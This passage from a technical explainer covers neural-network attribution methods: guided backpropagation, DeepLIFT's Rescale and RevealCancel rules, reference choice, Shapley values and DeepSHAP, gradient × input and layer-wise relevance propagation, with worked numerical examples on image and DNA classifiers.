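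Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) point out in *When Explanations Lie* that the extra mask also makes the backward pass nonlinear. For gradients, the map of the "dog" score minus the "ball" score equals the "dog" map minus the "ball" map, and reversing the sign of a score reverses the sign of its map. Neither holds for guided backpropagation, so subtracting one guided map from another is not equivalent to explaining the difference between the two scores. In the two-ReLU example, starting from −S instead of S gives 9 and 0, not −6 and 3.

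### Why guided maps look like the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argue in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that guided maps are clear because the method partly reconstructs the input image. They first analyzed an untrained network that has one convolutional layer with ReLUs, followed by a fully connected layer that computes the class scores. The weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation c. They proved that with enough filters, this network's guided map is approximately the input image, whichever class one chooses.

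To see why, consider one patch of the image, written as a list of pixel values y. Let wᵢ be the weights of the i-th filter, and vᵢ the weight that connects that filter's output at this patch to the class score. The patch's contribution to the guided map is

Σᵢ max(0, vᵢ) · wᵢ · 1[wᵢ·y > 0]

The condition wᵢ·y > 0 keeps only the filters that respond to the patch. Each of these filters points at least slightly in the direction of y. In directions at right angles to y, the filters are as likely to be positive as negative, so they cancel when one averages over many of them. What remains points along the patch itself. Averaged over all the filters, with zeros for those that don't respond, it is

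c/√(2π) · y/‖y‖

where ‖y‖ is the length of y, the square root of the sum of its squared values. For a patch of two pixels with values 3 and 4, and c = 1, the average is about 0.24 and 0.32, which is the patch multiplied by 0.08.

The factor max(0, vᵢ) is never negative, so it doesn't undo this result. Its average is c/√(2π) for every class. The choice of class affects only the random variation around the average, which shrinks as the number of filters grows.

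The reconstruction requires both masks. The gradient keeps the negative vᵢ, which cancel the positive ones. DeconvNet keeps filters whether or not they respond to the patch, and these filters also cancel out.

| Method | Class weights vᵢ | Filters wᵢ | Map from an untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | All | Those that respond to the patch | Noise |
| DeconvNet, no pooling | Positive only | All | Noise |
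| Guided backpropagation | Positive only | Those that respond to the patch | Approximately the image |

Adding up the overlapping patches gives an imperfect copy of the whole image. The formula divides each patch by its length, which strengthens faint patches relative to strong ones. To get the exact image, Nie and colleagues assume that all patches have the same length, and they ignore the borders. Patches in real photographs differ in length, but a picture with its faint regions strengthened would still be easy to recognise.

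The reconstruction also depends on each filter covering only a small part of the image. The number of filters needed grows roughly as p/ε², where p is the number of weights per filter and ε is the error. A 3-by-3 filter over three colours has 27 weights, so a few thousand filters are enough for an error of 0.1. In a fully connected layer, each unit has a weight for each of the 150,528 input values, so the same formula gives about 15 million units for the same error.

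Nie and colleagues tested these predictions on a photograph of a tabby cat. In an untrained convolutional network with 256 filters, only guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat. In an untrained fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, all three methods produced noise. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller image, the fully connected network gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

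Adding max pooling to the untrained convolutional network made DeconvNet produce a recognisable cat as well. The largest value in a neighbourhood usually comes from a filter that responds to the patch, so the pooling switches have roughly the same effect as the condition z > 0. This explains why DeconvNet failed on the network that Springenberg and colleagues built without pooling. But pooling discards some filters that respond and may keep some that don't, which could account for the texture-like patterns in DeconvNet pictures.

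### How far the analysis applies to trained networks

The proof relies on random weights, but training makes them far from random. Nie and colleagues extend the result to deeper untrained networks, with further approximations. For trained networks, they offer an informal argument in two parts.

The trained filters in early layers respond to particular patterns, especially edges. A patch without edges activates few ReLUs, so it drops out of the map, and later convolutional layers remove more patches. As a result, the map reconstructs only part of the image. Guided maps from VGG-16, a widely used 16-layer classifier, look much like the output of a simple edge detector, except that they also leave out some of the background.

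Second, they argue that the choice of class has little influence on which patches remain. The signal for any class passes through the thousands of units in the first fully connected layer, which follows the convolutional layers. Guided backpropagation adds these units' maps together with weights that are never negative, so if each unit would produce nearly the same map on its own, it hardly matters how strongly a class weights them.

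There is little evidence for that assumption. Nie and colleagues picked two of the units at random and showed that their weights have nearly identical histograms. But two units with the same distribution of weights can attach the large ones to different features. The conclusion for trained networks therefore depends on experiments rather than on the theory.

Those experiments mostly support it. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, Nie and colleagues chose two classes at random and measured the distance between the two classes' maps in VGG-16. The average distance was much larger for input gradients than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet. The gradients of an untrained VGG-16 also differed greatly between classes, even though those maps are noise, so a large distance does not prove that gradient maps contain useful information about the class. But a map that barely changes with the class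 cannot explain why the network preferred one class to another.

They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The guided map stayed almost the same, while the gradient map changed considerably. They take the change in the gradient map as further evidence that gradients are sensitive to the class. This evidence is weaker than the first because, as Smilkov and colleagues found, gradients can fluctuate sharply even when the predicted class stays the same.

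In another experiment, they kept the trained convolutional layers of VGG-16 and gave the fully connected layers random weights. The guided map looked almost the same as the fully trained network's, although the network could no longer classify anything. Randomising only the first convolutional layer made the map blurry. Researchers later examined this weakness more systematically with randomisation tests, and Sarpong and Commey use guided backpropagation as their example of a method that fails such tests because of its altered backward rule.

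Nie and colleagues' experiments support the claim that a guided map shows which details pass through the convolutional layers, but not which of those details favour a particular class. Their conclusion that guided maps are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions is too strong for a trained network, because its convolutional layers are part of how it decides. If a patch turns on few ReLUs, its absence from the map is information about the network.

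Sixt and colleagues reached a similar result on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 200 ImageNet images. They compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using a similarity index on which identical images score 1. Guided backpropagation and several other methods scored very close to 1, while the rest scored between 0.4 and 0.8. They also replaced the backward signal at the final layer with two unrelated random signals and followed both towards the pixels. With guided backpropagation, the signals became almost parallel on the way, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 (1 means the same direction), so the map retains almost no information about which class it started from.

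Sixt and colleagues suggest that researchers overlooked this problem partly because most pictures in the standard datasets contain only one kind of object. If a photograph shows a single dog, a map that outlines the dog looks like a good explanation of the "dog" score, and few people would check the map for "tennis ball". The problem is obvious in a photograph of a dog next to a cat, because the maps for "dog" and "cat" are nearly identical. Guided Grad-CAM is meant to compensate by multiplying the guided map by a coarser map that does depend on the class.

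## DeepLIFT (Shrikumar et al. 2017)

DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) measures each feature's contribution relative to a neutral reference input. Shrikumar and colleagues motivated the method with two tiny networks in which gradients are misleading.

### Saturation and thresholds

One of these networks has two inputs, i₁ and i₂:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂)

Setting either input to 1 raises y from 0 to its maximum of 1, much as a visible face or a visible tail might each be enough for the class "dog". When both inputs are 1, they together account for the whole output, since y would be 0 without them. Yet the gradient, occlusion and guided backpropagation all give both inputs zero importance, a problem called saturation. The gradient is zero because the ReLU receives −1 and is off. Occlusion gives zero because removing one input leaves the other to keep y at 1. Guided backpropagation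 would give zero even if the ReLU were on, because more activity in this ReLU lowers y.

The other network is a single ReLU with a bias of −10:

y = ReLU(x − 10)

As x rises from 9.9 to 10.1, the output rises only from 0 to 0.1, but the gradient jumps from 0 to 1. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a common way to compute contributions, makes the jump larger. The contribution of x goes from 0 to 10.1, about a hundred times the output, and the bias contributes the remaining −10.

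### References, multipliers and the chain rule

To apply DeepLIFT, one first chooses a reference input and runs it through the network. Each unit then has two values, its actual value t and its reference value t⁰, and the difference between them is Δt = t − t⁰. DeepLIFT gives each input xᵢ a contribution C(xᵢ, t) to this difference, under the condition that the contributions add up:

Σᵢ C(xᵢ, t) = Δt

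For a whole classifier, DeepLIFT's pixel scores add up to the class score for the image minus the class score for the reference. Shrikumar and colleagues call this property summation-to-delta, but the more common name is completeness.

Many different sets of contributions would satisfy this condition. DeepLIFT builds one from local rules, which use a quantity called the multiplier:

m(x, t) = C(x, t) / Δx

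The multiplier plays the role of a derivative, but it describes the whole step from the reference to the actual value instead of an infinitesimal one. Multipliers also follow a chain rule. If inputs xᵢ feed hidden units yⱼ, which feed an output z, then

m(xᵢ, z) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ, yⱼ) · m(yⱼ, z)

This rule preserves completeness from layer to layer. The contribution of xᵢ to z is Δxᵢ times this sum. Since the inputs' contributions to each hidden unit yⱼ add up to Δyⱼ, their contributions to z add up to Σⱼ Δyⱼ · m(yⱼ, z), which equals Δz. DeepLIFT can therefore work backwards through the network, as backpropagation does. It needs two forward passes, one for the input and one for the reference, and one backward pass.

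### The Linear and Rescale rules

The Linear rule applies to fully connected and convolutional layers before their ReLUs. If y = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, then Δy = Σᵢ wᵢΔxᵢ, so the multiplier for each input is its weight. The bias is the same for the input and the reference, so it cancels and receives no contribution.

The Rescale rule covers functions with one input, such as the ReLU. Completeness leaves no choice here, since the single input must account for the whole change, and the multiplier is

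m(x, y) = Δy / Δx

The ratio Δy/Δx is the slope of the straight line between the reference point and the actual point on the function's graph. If Δx is close to zero, the division becomes unstable, so DeepLIFT uses the derivative instead.

With a reference of zero for both inputs, the saturated network gives these values:

| Quantity | Reference (0, 0) | Input (1, 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
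| z = 1 − i₁ − i₂ | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| h = ReLU(z) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| y = 1 − h | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The multiplier is −1 from each input to z, 0.5 from z to h (−1 divided by −2), and −1 from h to y. Their product is 0.5, so each input contributes 0.5, and the two contributions add up to the change of 1 in the output.

The threshold causes no jump either. With a reference of 0, the contribution of x is 0 at 9.9 and 0.1 at 10.1, the same as the output.

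For a ReLU, the Rescale multiplier always lies between 0 and 1. The backward pass therefore works like ordinary backpropagation, but with a fraction in place of the on-off mask, and negative signals still pass through. In the two-ReLU network from the discussion of guided backpropagation, x₁ contributes 14.4 through the ReLU that raises the class score and −9 through the one that lowers it, for a total of 5.4. x₂ contributes −2.4, so the contributions sum to 3, the full class score.

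### The RevealCancel rule

Rescale can still give a misleading answer when inputs cancel each other out inside a unit. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes the smaller of two numbers:

min(i₁, i₂) = i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂)

With i₁ = 3, i₂ = 2 and a reference of zero for both, the ReLU receives i₁ − i₂ = 1 and outputs 1, so its multiplier is 1. Through the ReLU, i₁ contributes 3 and i₂ contributes −2. The network subtracts the ReLU's output from i₁, so the total contributions are 3 − 3 = 0 for i₁ and 0 + 2 = 2 for i₂. Rescale gives all the credit to the smaller input, even though the minimum would be 0 if either input were 0.

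The credit also switches abruptly. Rescale assigns all of it to i₂ at (2.1, 2) and all of it to i₁ at (1.9, 2), although the output hardly changes. Measuring differences from a reference therefore doesn't remove every jump, though it does remove the one in the single-ReLU example.

The RevealCancel rule treats the positive and negative influences on a unit separately. It splits the change in the unit's input into Δx⁺, the sum of all the positive terms, and Δx⁻, the sum of all the negative ones. It then measures the effect of each part twice, once with the other part absent and once with it present, and takes the average:

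Δy⁺ = ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰)] + ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]

Δy⁻ = ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰)] + ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁺)]

Each part has its own multiplier, Δy⁺/Δx⁺ or Δy⁻/Δx⁻.

In the example, Δx⁺ is 3 and comes from i₁, while Δx⁻ is −2 and comes from i₂. Adding the positive part first raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 3, and adding it second raises the output from 0 to 1, so Δy⁺, the average change, is 2. Adding the negative part first changes nothing, and adding it second lowers the output from 3 to 1, so Δy⁻ is −1. After the subtraction, i₁ contributes 3 − 2 = 1 and i₂ contributes 0 + 1 = 1.

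| Rule | i₁ = 3 | i₂ = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| RevealCancel | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In a deeper network, the positive and negative parts of a unit's change can cancel exactly, leaving the unit at its reference value. A multiplier of zero would then lose both parts. DeepLIFT avoids this by passing them back separately, with half of the connection's weight going to the positive side of the next unit and half to the negative side.

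Rescale is sometimes a better rule than RevealCancel. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(x − 5), its reference input is 0, and anything below 5 is noise. If its inputs add 6 and subtract 4, the total is 2 and the unit outputs 0. Rescale then gives both parts a contribution of 0. RevealCancel gives them 0.5 and −0.5, because the positive part alone would have turned the unit on. These contributions still sum to the change in the unit's output, but they add noise to the map.

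### Why DeepLIFT explains the class score

Completeness causes a difficulty when the output being explained is a probability, because a probability can't exceed 1. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, applied to x₁ + x₂. If the reference for both inputs is 0, the reference output is 0.5. When x₁ is 50 and x₂ is 0, the output is almost 1, and x₁ contributes 0.5. When both are 100, the output is still almost 1, but each contributes 0.25, so the score of x₁ has halved even though its value has doubled.

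They therefore explain the score that enters the sigmoid or softmax, where the contributions are 50 and 0 in the first case and 100 each in the second. A class score can contain a part that is common to all the classes and has no effect on the probabilities, as Srinivas and Fleuret's argument showed for gradients. To remove it, Shrikumar and colleagues subtract the feature's average contribution over all n classes:

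C′(x, c) = C(x, c) − (1/n) · Σₖ C(x, k)

For example, a pixel that contributes 3 to "dog", 1 to "ball" and 0 to "car" has an average contribution of 1.33, so its corrected contribution to "dog" is 1.67.

This correction gives every class the same weight. In a network with 1,000 classes, it compares "dog" with an average that consists mostly of classes nobody would confuse with a dog. When a class has an obvious rival, comparing just those two classes is more informative, as with gradients.

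### The digit test

Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on MNIST by erasing parts of one digit to turn it into another, such as the left side of an 8 to make it look like a 3. Their convolutional network classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly. For each image, they computed every pixel's score for the original class minus its score for the target class, and ranked the pixels by this difference. They erased up to 157 pixels (20% of the image), skipping any whose difference was not positive. They measured how far this moved the log-odds from the original class towards the target, using 1,000 images of the original class.

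DeepLIFT with RevealCancel moved the log-odds further than the other backward methods did. Using Rescale in some layers made the results worse. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from the reference to the input, did about as well as the gradient multiplied by the input. Shrikumar and colleagues infer from this that saturation and thresholds cause few problems on MNIST. DeepLIFT's advantage here therefore seems to come from how RevealCancel handles cancellation, rather than from fixing saturation and thresholds, the two problems that motivated the method.

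Guided backpropagation did poorly on this test, which compares maps for two classes. Shrikumar et al. attribute this to the method discarding negative signals. Nie et al. found that guided backpropagation maps hardly change with the class, which may also explain the poor result.

The pixel-erasing test also suits DeepLIFT because erasing a pixel sets it to zero, the reference value, so the test measures almost exactly what DeepLIFT is designed to estimate. The test is good evidence that the scores predict what happens when pixels return to the reference, but it doesn't show that zero is the right reference.

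### The DNA test

The second experiment used simulated DNA, so the correct answer was known. Proteins that regulate genes attach to short patterns of letters called motifs, and biologists train networks on DNA partly to discover them. Shrikumar and colleagues generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted motifs for two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, at random positions, with up to three copies of each. A quarter of the sequences contained both kinds of motif, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither.

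The researchers trained one network to predict whether a sequence contained GATA1, TAL1, or both, as three separate yes-or-no tasks. In each test sequence, they found the five best matches to each motif and added up the importance each method gave to the letters in each match. A good method should give TAL1 motifs high scores for the TAL1 task and low scores for the GATA1 task. For the task that requires both, it should score TAL1 motifs higher when GATA1 is also present. Stronger matches should also receive higher scores.

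| Method | Result in the DNA test |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation × input | Gave TAL1 motifs positive scores for the GATA1 task. Scores for the task requiring both motifs were no higher when both were present |
| Gradient × input | Scores jumped at a certain match strength and then hardly rose. Sometimes missed TAL1 in the task requiring both motifs |
| Integrated gradients | Scores rose gradually, but sometimes missed TAL1 in the task requiring both motifs |
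| DeepLIFT, Rescale in all layers | Scores rose gradually, but sometimes missed TAL1 in the task requiring both motifs |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel in all layers | Found both motifs, with some noise |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer | Found both motifs, with less noise |

The jump in the gradient scores is an example of the threshold problem. A unit that detects a motif switches on once the match is good enough, and its gradient then has its full size even if the match is weak. Guided backpropagation had the same problem. In one sequence, CAGTTG had appeared by chance. It is a weak match to the true motif, CAGATG, and such matches could receive unduly high scores.

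The missed TAL1 motifs resemble the minimum example. When a task requires both motifs, the answer depends on whichever is weaker, so methods that give all the credit to one input will miss the other. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer, where the network combines the motifs, corrected this.

On the simulated sequences, Rescale did better in the convolutional layers. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that these layers act as motif detectors, so a unit that stays off has probably received only noise. In that case, RevealCancel gives contributions to inputs that had no effect. But Rescale made the results worse on MNIST, so the best combination of rules depends on the network and the data. A biologist looking for unknown motifs cannot check which combination works, as the researchers could with simulated sequences.

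Neither test used photographs. An earlier preprint, *Not Just A Black Box* by Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), showed DeepLIFT maps for a version of VGG-16 on 64-by-64 photographs, but compared them with gradient maps only by eye.

### Choosing a reference

DeepLIFT assigns zero contribution to any feature whose value equals its reference value, however the network uses that feature. Black pixels therefore receive no attribution when the reference image is black. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, showed this effect on CIFAR-10 images of a dark plane, a dark horse and an ostrich. With a single black reference, the objects' dark pixels received very little attribution. Averaging the maps over 1,000 random training images as references gave those pixels a large share.

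The same problem affects the digit test. The empty centre of a handwritten 0 is evidence that it isn't an 8, but the centre scores zero against an empty reference because it has the background colour. Chen and colleagues found that these pixels received credit when a set of other images was used as references.

Ancona and colleagues defend an all-zero reference input as reasonable because a network's scores for it are often near zero, but they acknowledge that the choice is arbitrary.

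The choice of reference can matter a great deal for DNA sequences. Networks usually receive each letter as four numbers, one for each of A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the others. An all-zero reference therefore represents no letter. Suppose a filter has weights of 2, 1, 1 and 0 for A, C, G and T at some position. Subtracting their mean of 1 from each weight and adding 1 to the bias leaves the filter's output unchanged for every real sequence. But with an all-zero reference, an A's contribution to the filter falls from 2 to 1, and a T's from 0 to −1. In their preprint, Shrikumar and colleagues recommend this adjustment because an all-zero input then produces the same filter output as the average over the four letters.

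In the 2017 experiment, Shrikumar et al. used the background frequencies of the letters as the reference (0.3 for A and T, 0.2 for C and G). They also got sensible results by shuffling each sequence several times and averaging the scores over the shuffled versions. Shuffling keeps the same letters but changes their order, so the comparison isolates the effect of order, which motifs depend on. One shuffle isn't enough, because at these frequencies about a quarter of the positions keep their letter by chance and therefore score zero.

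Different references can also suit different questions. Chen and colleagues explained a network's prediction of the risk that a 74-year-old man would die within 15 years. With the general population as the reference, his age and sex dominated the explanation. With other older men as the reference, his sex no longer mattered, his age mattered less, and his physical activity mattered much more. They suggest grouping people by features a patient can't change, such as age and sex, and taking the references from the patient's own group. Both explanations are correct, but only the second would help a doctor who wants to know how this patient differs from other men his age.

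### Max pooling and products

The three rules don't cover max pooling, and Shrikumar and colleagues left open how to handle it. Neither of their two experiments used max pooling. The digit network used strided convolutions instead of pooling, and the DNA network used average pooling, which is linear. But many image classifiers, including VGG-16, use max pooling.

Suppose a max-pooling unit receives 5 and 3, and its reference inputs are 1 and 4. Its output rises from 4 to 5, a difference of 1. Ancona and colleagues kept the ordinary gradient at pooling layers, as DeepLIFT's public code did in 2017. The gradient for the larger input is 1 and that input has risen by 4, so its contribution is 4 and completeness fails. Under the rule in the 2016 preprint, the larger input gets the whole difference of 1. This restores completeness in most cases, but it does not account for the second input's fall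 from 4 to 3, and it fails if the larger input equals its reference while the maximum has changed.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed a fairer division that averages each input's effect over the orders in which the inputs could change. If the first input changes first, the maximum rises from 4 to 5, and if it changes second, the maximum rises from 3 to 5. The first input's contribution therefore averages 1.5, and the other input's is −0.5. Computing this directly takes time proportional to M·2^M for M inputs, but sorting the inputs reduces this to M².

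They also asked people to divide a $5 prize among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and were paid as a group for the highest score. Averaging each man's contribution over every order in which the men could join the group gives them $3, $2 and $0, while a rule that rewards only the maximum gives the first man everything. The most common answer among 52 participants agreed much better with the averaged division than with DeepLIFT's. This is evidence about what people consider fair, and perhaps about which explanations they will find natural, but not about how a network works.

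Products of units cause a similar failure. Ancona and colleagues point out that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule isn't complete for the function

h = ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂)

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, both ReLUs output 2, so h is 4. With both inputs at their reference value of zero, h is 0, so the contributions should add up to 4. Ancona and colleagues' version of DeepLIFT multiplies each factor's change by the ordinary derivative of the product, which is the value of the other factor, here 2. Each ReLU's output has risen by 2, so each input gets 2 × 2 = 4. The total is 8, twice the true change, because each contribution is calculated as if the other factor were already 2 at the reference.

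This matters for recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which process text word by word and use gates that multiply one signal by another. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT failed to give meaningful results on an LSTM that classified film reviews as positive or negative, and they advise against using this version on such networks.

The 2016 preprint solves this problem with a rule for products that the 2017 paper doesn't repeat. For a product of two units a and b, the rule sets the multiplier of a to b⁰ + ½Δb and the multiplier of b to a⁰ + ½Δa, so that each factor gets half of the joint effect. In the example, both multipliers are 0 + 1 = 1, each input contributes 2, and the total is 4. Products are therefore a problem only for versions of DeepLIFT that lack such a rule. Even so, Shrikumar and colleagues listed the use of DeepLIFT on recurrent networks as an open question in 2017.

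### Shapley values and DeepSHAP

Averaging over orders comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a group's winnings among its members. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature switches from its reference value to its actual value, over all possible orders of switching the features. Lundberg and Lee argue that explanations should use these values because they are the only way of dividing the output that has all three of these properties: the scores are complete, missing features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes in a way that increases that feature's effect or leaves it the same.

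The earlier one-ReLU network, with x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1 and a score of 12, is small enough for an exact calculation. If x₁ switches first, the score rises from 0 to 15, and x₂ then lowers it to 12. If x₂ switches first, the score stays at 0, and x₁ then raises it to 12. Averaged over the two orders, x₁ contributes 13.5 and x₂ contributes −1.5.

| Method, with a reference of zero | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
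| Occlusion | 12 | −3 | 9 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 14.4 | −2.4 | 12 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 13.5 | −1.5 | 12 |
| Shapley value | 13.5 | −1.5 | 12 |

RevealCancel matches the Shapley values here because only one positive and one negative input feed the ReLU. In *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) explain how both DeepLIFT rules relate to Shapley values more generally. Rescale treats all of a unit's inputs as a single player and divides that player's share in proportion to each input's term in the sum. RevealCancel groups the inputs into two players, one positive and one negative, calculates the players' Shapley values exactly, and then divides each share proportionally. Chen, Lundberg and Lee compared the rules' results with the exact Shapley values for a ReLU with four inputs. A modified version of RevealCancel came much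 closer than Rescale and somewhat closer than the original RevealCancel.

Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for a large network because the number of feature subsets doubles with each added feature. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) therefore proposed DeepLIFT as a fast approximation that needs no random sampling. However, DeepLIFT's local rules and chain rule bias its estimates, according to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022). A method called DASP is less biased, but the number of model runs it needs ranges from the number of features to roughly the square of that number. For a 784-pixel digit, that is between 784 and about 600,000 runs.

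Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced Deep SHAP, which uses DeepLIFT's chain rule to pass Shapley values for small components back through the network. They based the components' rules on the exact Shapley values of linear layers, max pooling and one-input functions. They gave limited evidence that this improves the maps. When they repeated the digit test with 20 images, turning 8s into 3s, methods that approximated Shapley values more closely changed the log-odds more.

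The original version used the average input as its only reference. Chen and colleagues showed that one should instead compute the contributions for each reference separately and then average them. The results differ for a nonlinear function. For example, ReLU(x) outputs 1 at x = 1, and it outputs 0 and 2 at the references −2 and 2. The contributions are therefore 1 and −1, which average to 0. Using the average reference, 0, gives a contribution of 1 instead. Averaging the contributions is right for this set of references because it makes the scores add up to the output minus the average output over the references, which is 1 − 1 = 0.

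Chen and colleagues' version, written DeepSHAP, also works on chains of different kinds of models, such as a neural network that feeds a set of decision trees. In their 2021 paper, they used it to explain such a chain for handwritten zeros. DeepSHAP predicted the effect of removing the highest-scoring pixels about as well as the best sampling method, and ran at least ten times faster. They caution that two networks that compute the same function can receive different attributions. They recommend DeepSHAP for debugging models and finding leads for further research, and suggest that exact methods or simpler models may suit high-stakes decisions better.

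### Software and use in genomics

Most current software implements only the Rescale rule. Ancona and colleagues showed that replacing the derivative of each nonlinear function during ordinary backpropagation produces this rule, which makes it easy to add to existing tools. In Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch, *DeepLift* supports only Rescale, with RevealCancel promised for a later release. Its *deep lift shap* method, which handles several references, also uses Rescale. PyHealth, a toolkit for medical models, applies Rescale to functions that act on one value at a time and ordinary gradients to everything else, so the double counting of products can affect it.

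According to the guide to the original DeepLIFT code, in a copy on GitLink, users whose networks the code doesn't support can use Captum or two similar tools, but none of these supports RevealCancel. The R package innsight, from bips-hb, offers both Rescale and RevealCancel.

Today, a map labelled "DeepLIFT" therefore usually comes from the Rescale rule, which failed on the minimum example and did worse than RevealCancel in the digit test. The 2017 paper's results for RevealCancel don't apply to such a map.

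In genomics, the usual alternative to DeepLIFT is to change each letter of a sequence in turn and record the effect on the output. A sequence of 200 letters has 600 such changes, each of which needs a forward pass, whereas DeepLIFT needs one backward pass per reference. The genomics toolkit tangermeme combines the Rescale rule with averaging over several reference sequences and calls the method DeepLIFT/SHAP. Its *Tutorial A3 Deep LIFT SHAP* describes the choice of reference as critical but fairly straightforward for DNA. Photographs have no reference as natural as a shuffled DNA sequence, since shuffling their pixels gives an image unlike anything the network has seen.

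## Gradient × input, relevance propagation, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM

DeepLIFT is one of several methods that use a backward pass to compute how much each input contributes to the output. Gradient × input, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and the basic form of relevance propagation differ only in the slope they use at each nonlinear unit and in the reference they assume.

### Gradient × input

The simplest of these methods multiplies each input value by its derivative:

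Cᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S_c/∂xᵢ

Gradient × input uses the same backward pass as an input gradient, but then multiplies each derivative by its pixel value and adds the products for red, green and blue instead of taking absolute values. Shrikumar and colleagues describe the result in their 2016 preprint as a first-order Taylor estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) note in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that practitioners regularly inspect the products of coefficients and feature values to debug linear models, which makes the product of gradient and input a natural starting point for a deep network.

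In the one-ReLU network with x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1 and a score of 12, the derivatives are 6 and −3, so the contributions are 18 and −3. These add up to 15 rather than 12 because they leave out the bias, which is −1 and has a derivative of 3, so it contributes −3. The input contributions alone usually don't add up to a ReLU network's score, but the input and bias contributions together always do, because the network is exactly linear as long as no ReLU switches on or off.

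Gradient × input maps look sharper than plain gradient maps, but Ancona and colleagues caution that it is unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the input image itself. A pixel with the value zero always scores zero, so the method has an implicit reference of zero. Which pixels have that value depends on how the data were prepared. Ancona and colleagues scaled their handwritten digits from −1 for the background to 1 for the pen stroke, so the background can receive nonzero scores but a mid-grey pixel can't. On a scale from 0 to 1, the background would always score zero.

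### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) treat attribution as a kind of bookkeeping in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The output starts with a quantity called relevance, equal to its own score, and each layer hands its relevance down to the layer below without changing the total:

f(x) = Σ R (last hidden layer) = … = Σ R (pixels)

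This requirement still allows many different maps, some of them useless. For example, one could give every pixel a positive share of a positive score. The total would be correct, but no pixel could ever count against the class. Bach and colleagues therefore divide a unit's relevance in proportion to what each input supplied in the forward pass. If unit i has the value xᵢ and feeds unit j through the weight wᵢⱼ, it supplies the term zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ. The terms and the bias add up to zⱼ, and unit i receives

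Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

This share can become huge when zⱼ is close to zero. Terms of 5 and −4.99 add up to 0.01, so they would receive 500 and −499 times the unit's relevance. The epsilon rule limits this by adding a small constant ε to the divisor, with the same sign as zⱼ:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

The full procedure has three steps:

1. Run the image through the network. Set the relevance of the chosen class to its score and the relevance of all other classes to zero.
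2. Divide each unit's relevance among its inputs by the epsilon rule. A unit in the layer below adds up the shares it receives from all the units it feeds.
3. Repeat this layer by layer until the relevance reaches the pixels.

The epsilon rule conserves relevance only approximately. For a positive zⱼ, the fraction that reaches the inputs is 1 − (bⱼ + ε)/(zⱼ + ε), where bⱼ is the bias. The bias and the stabilising constant ε absorb the rest, which is nearly all of the relevance when ε is very large. If bⱼ is less than −ε, the fraction exceeds 1 and total relevance increases.

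In the one-ReLU network, the ReLU starts with a relevance of 12. Its input is 4, the sum of 6 from x₁, −1 from x₂ and −1 from the bias. With a negligible ε, x₁ receives 6/4 × 12 = 18 and x₂ receives −1/4 × 12 = −3, the same values as gradient × input.

The match isn't a coincidence, although Bach and colleagues derived the rule without using derivatives and stress that it also works for functions that have none. Shrikumar and colleagues proved in the preprint that the two methods are equivalent in ReLU networks. To see why, write each unit's relevance as its output hⱼ times a coefficient ρⱼ. The basic rule then becomes

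Rᵢ = xᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · (hⱼ / zⱼ) · ρⱼ

When a ReLU is on, hⱼ equals zⱼ and the ratio is 1, and when it is off, hⱼ and the ratio are both 0. These are the ReLU's derivatives, so the coefficients ρ follow ordinary backpropagation, and the relevance of a pixel is its value times its gradient. The proof assumes that the divisor includes the bias, ε is negligible and the calculation starts from the class score. The proof also shows that small values of zⱼ are harmless in a ReLU network, because the unit's relevance shrinks along with the divisor.

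The equivalence doesn't extend to every version of relevance propagation. Another rule from the same paper divides relevance separately among the positive and the negative terms, then weights the two groups by α and β, which add to 1. With α = 2 and β = −1, x₁ receives 24 in the example, while x₂ and the bias receive −6 each. A map labelled "LRP" may therefore be the same as gradient × input or quite different, depending on the rule.

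### Integrated gradients

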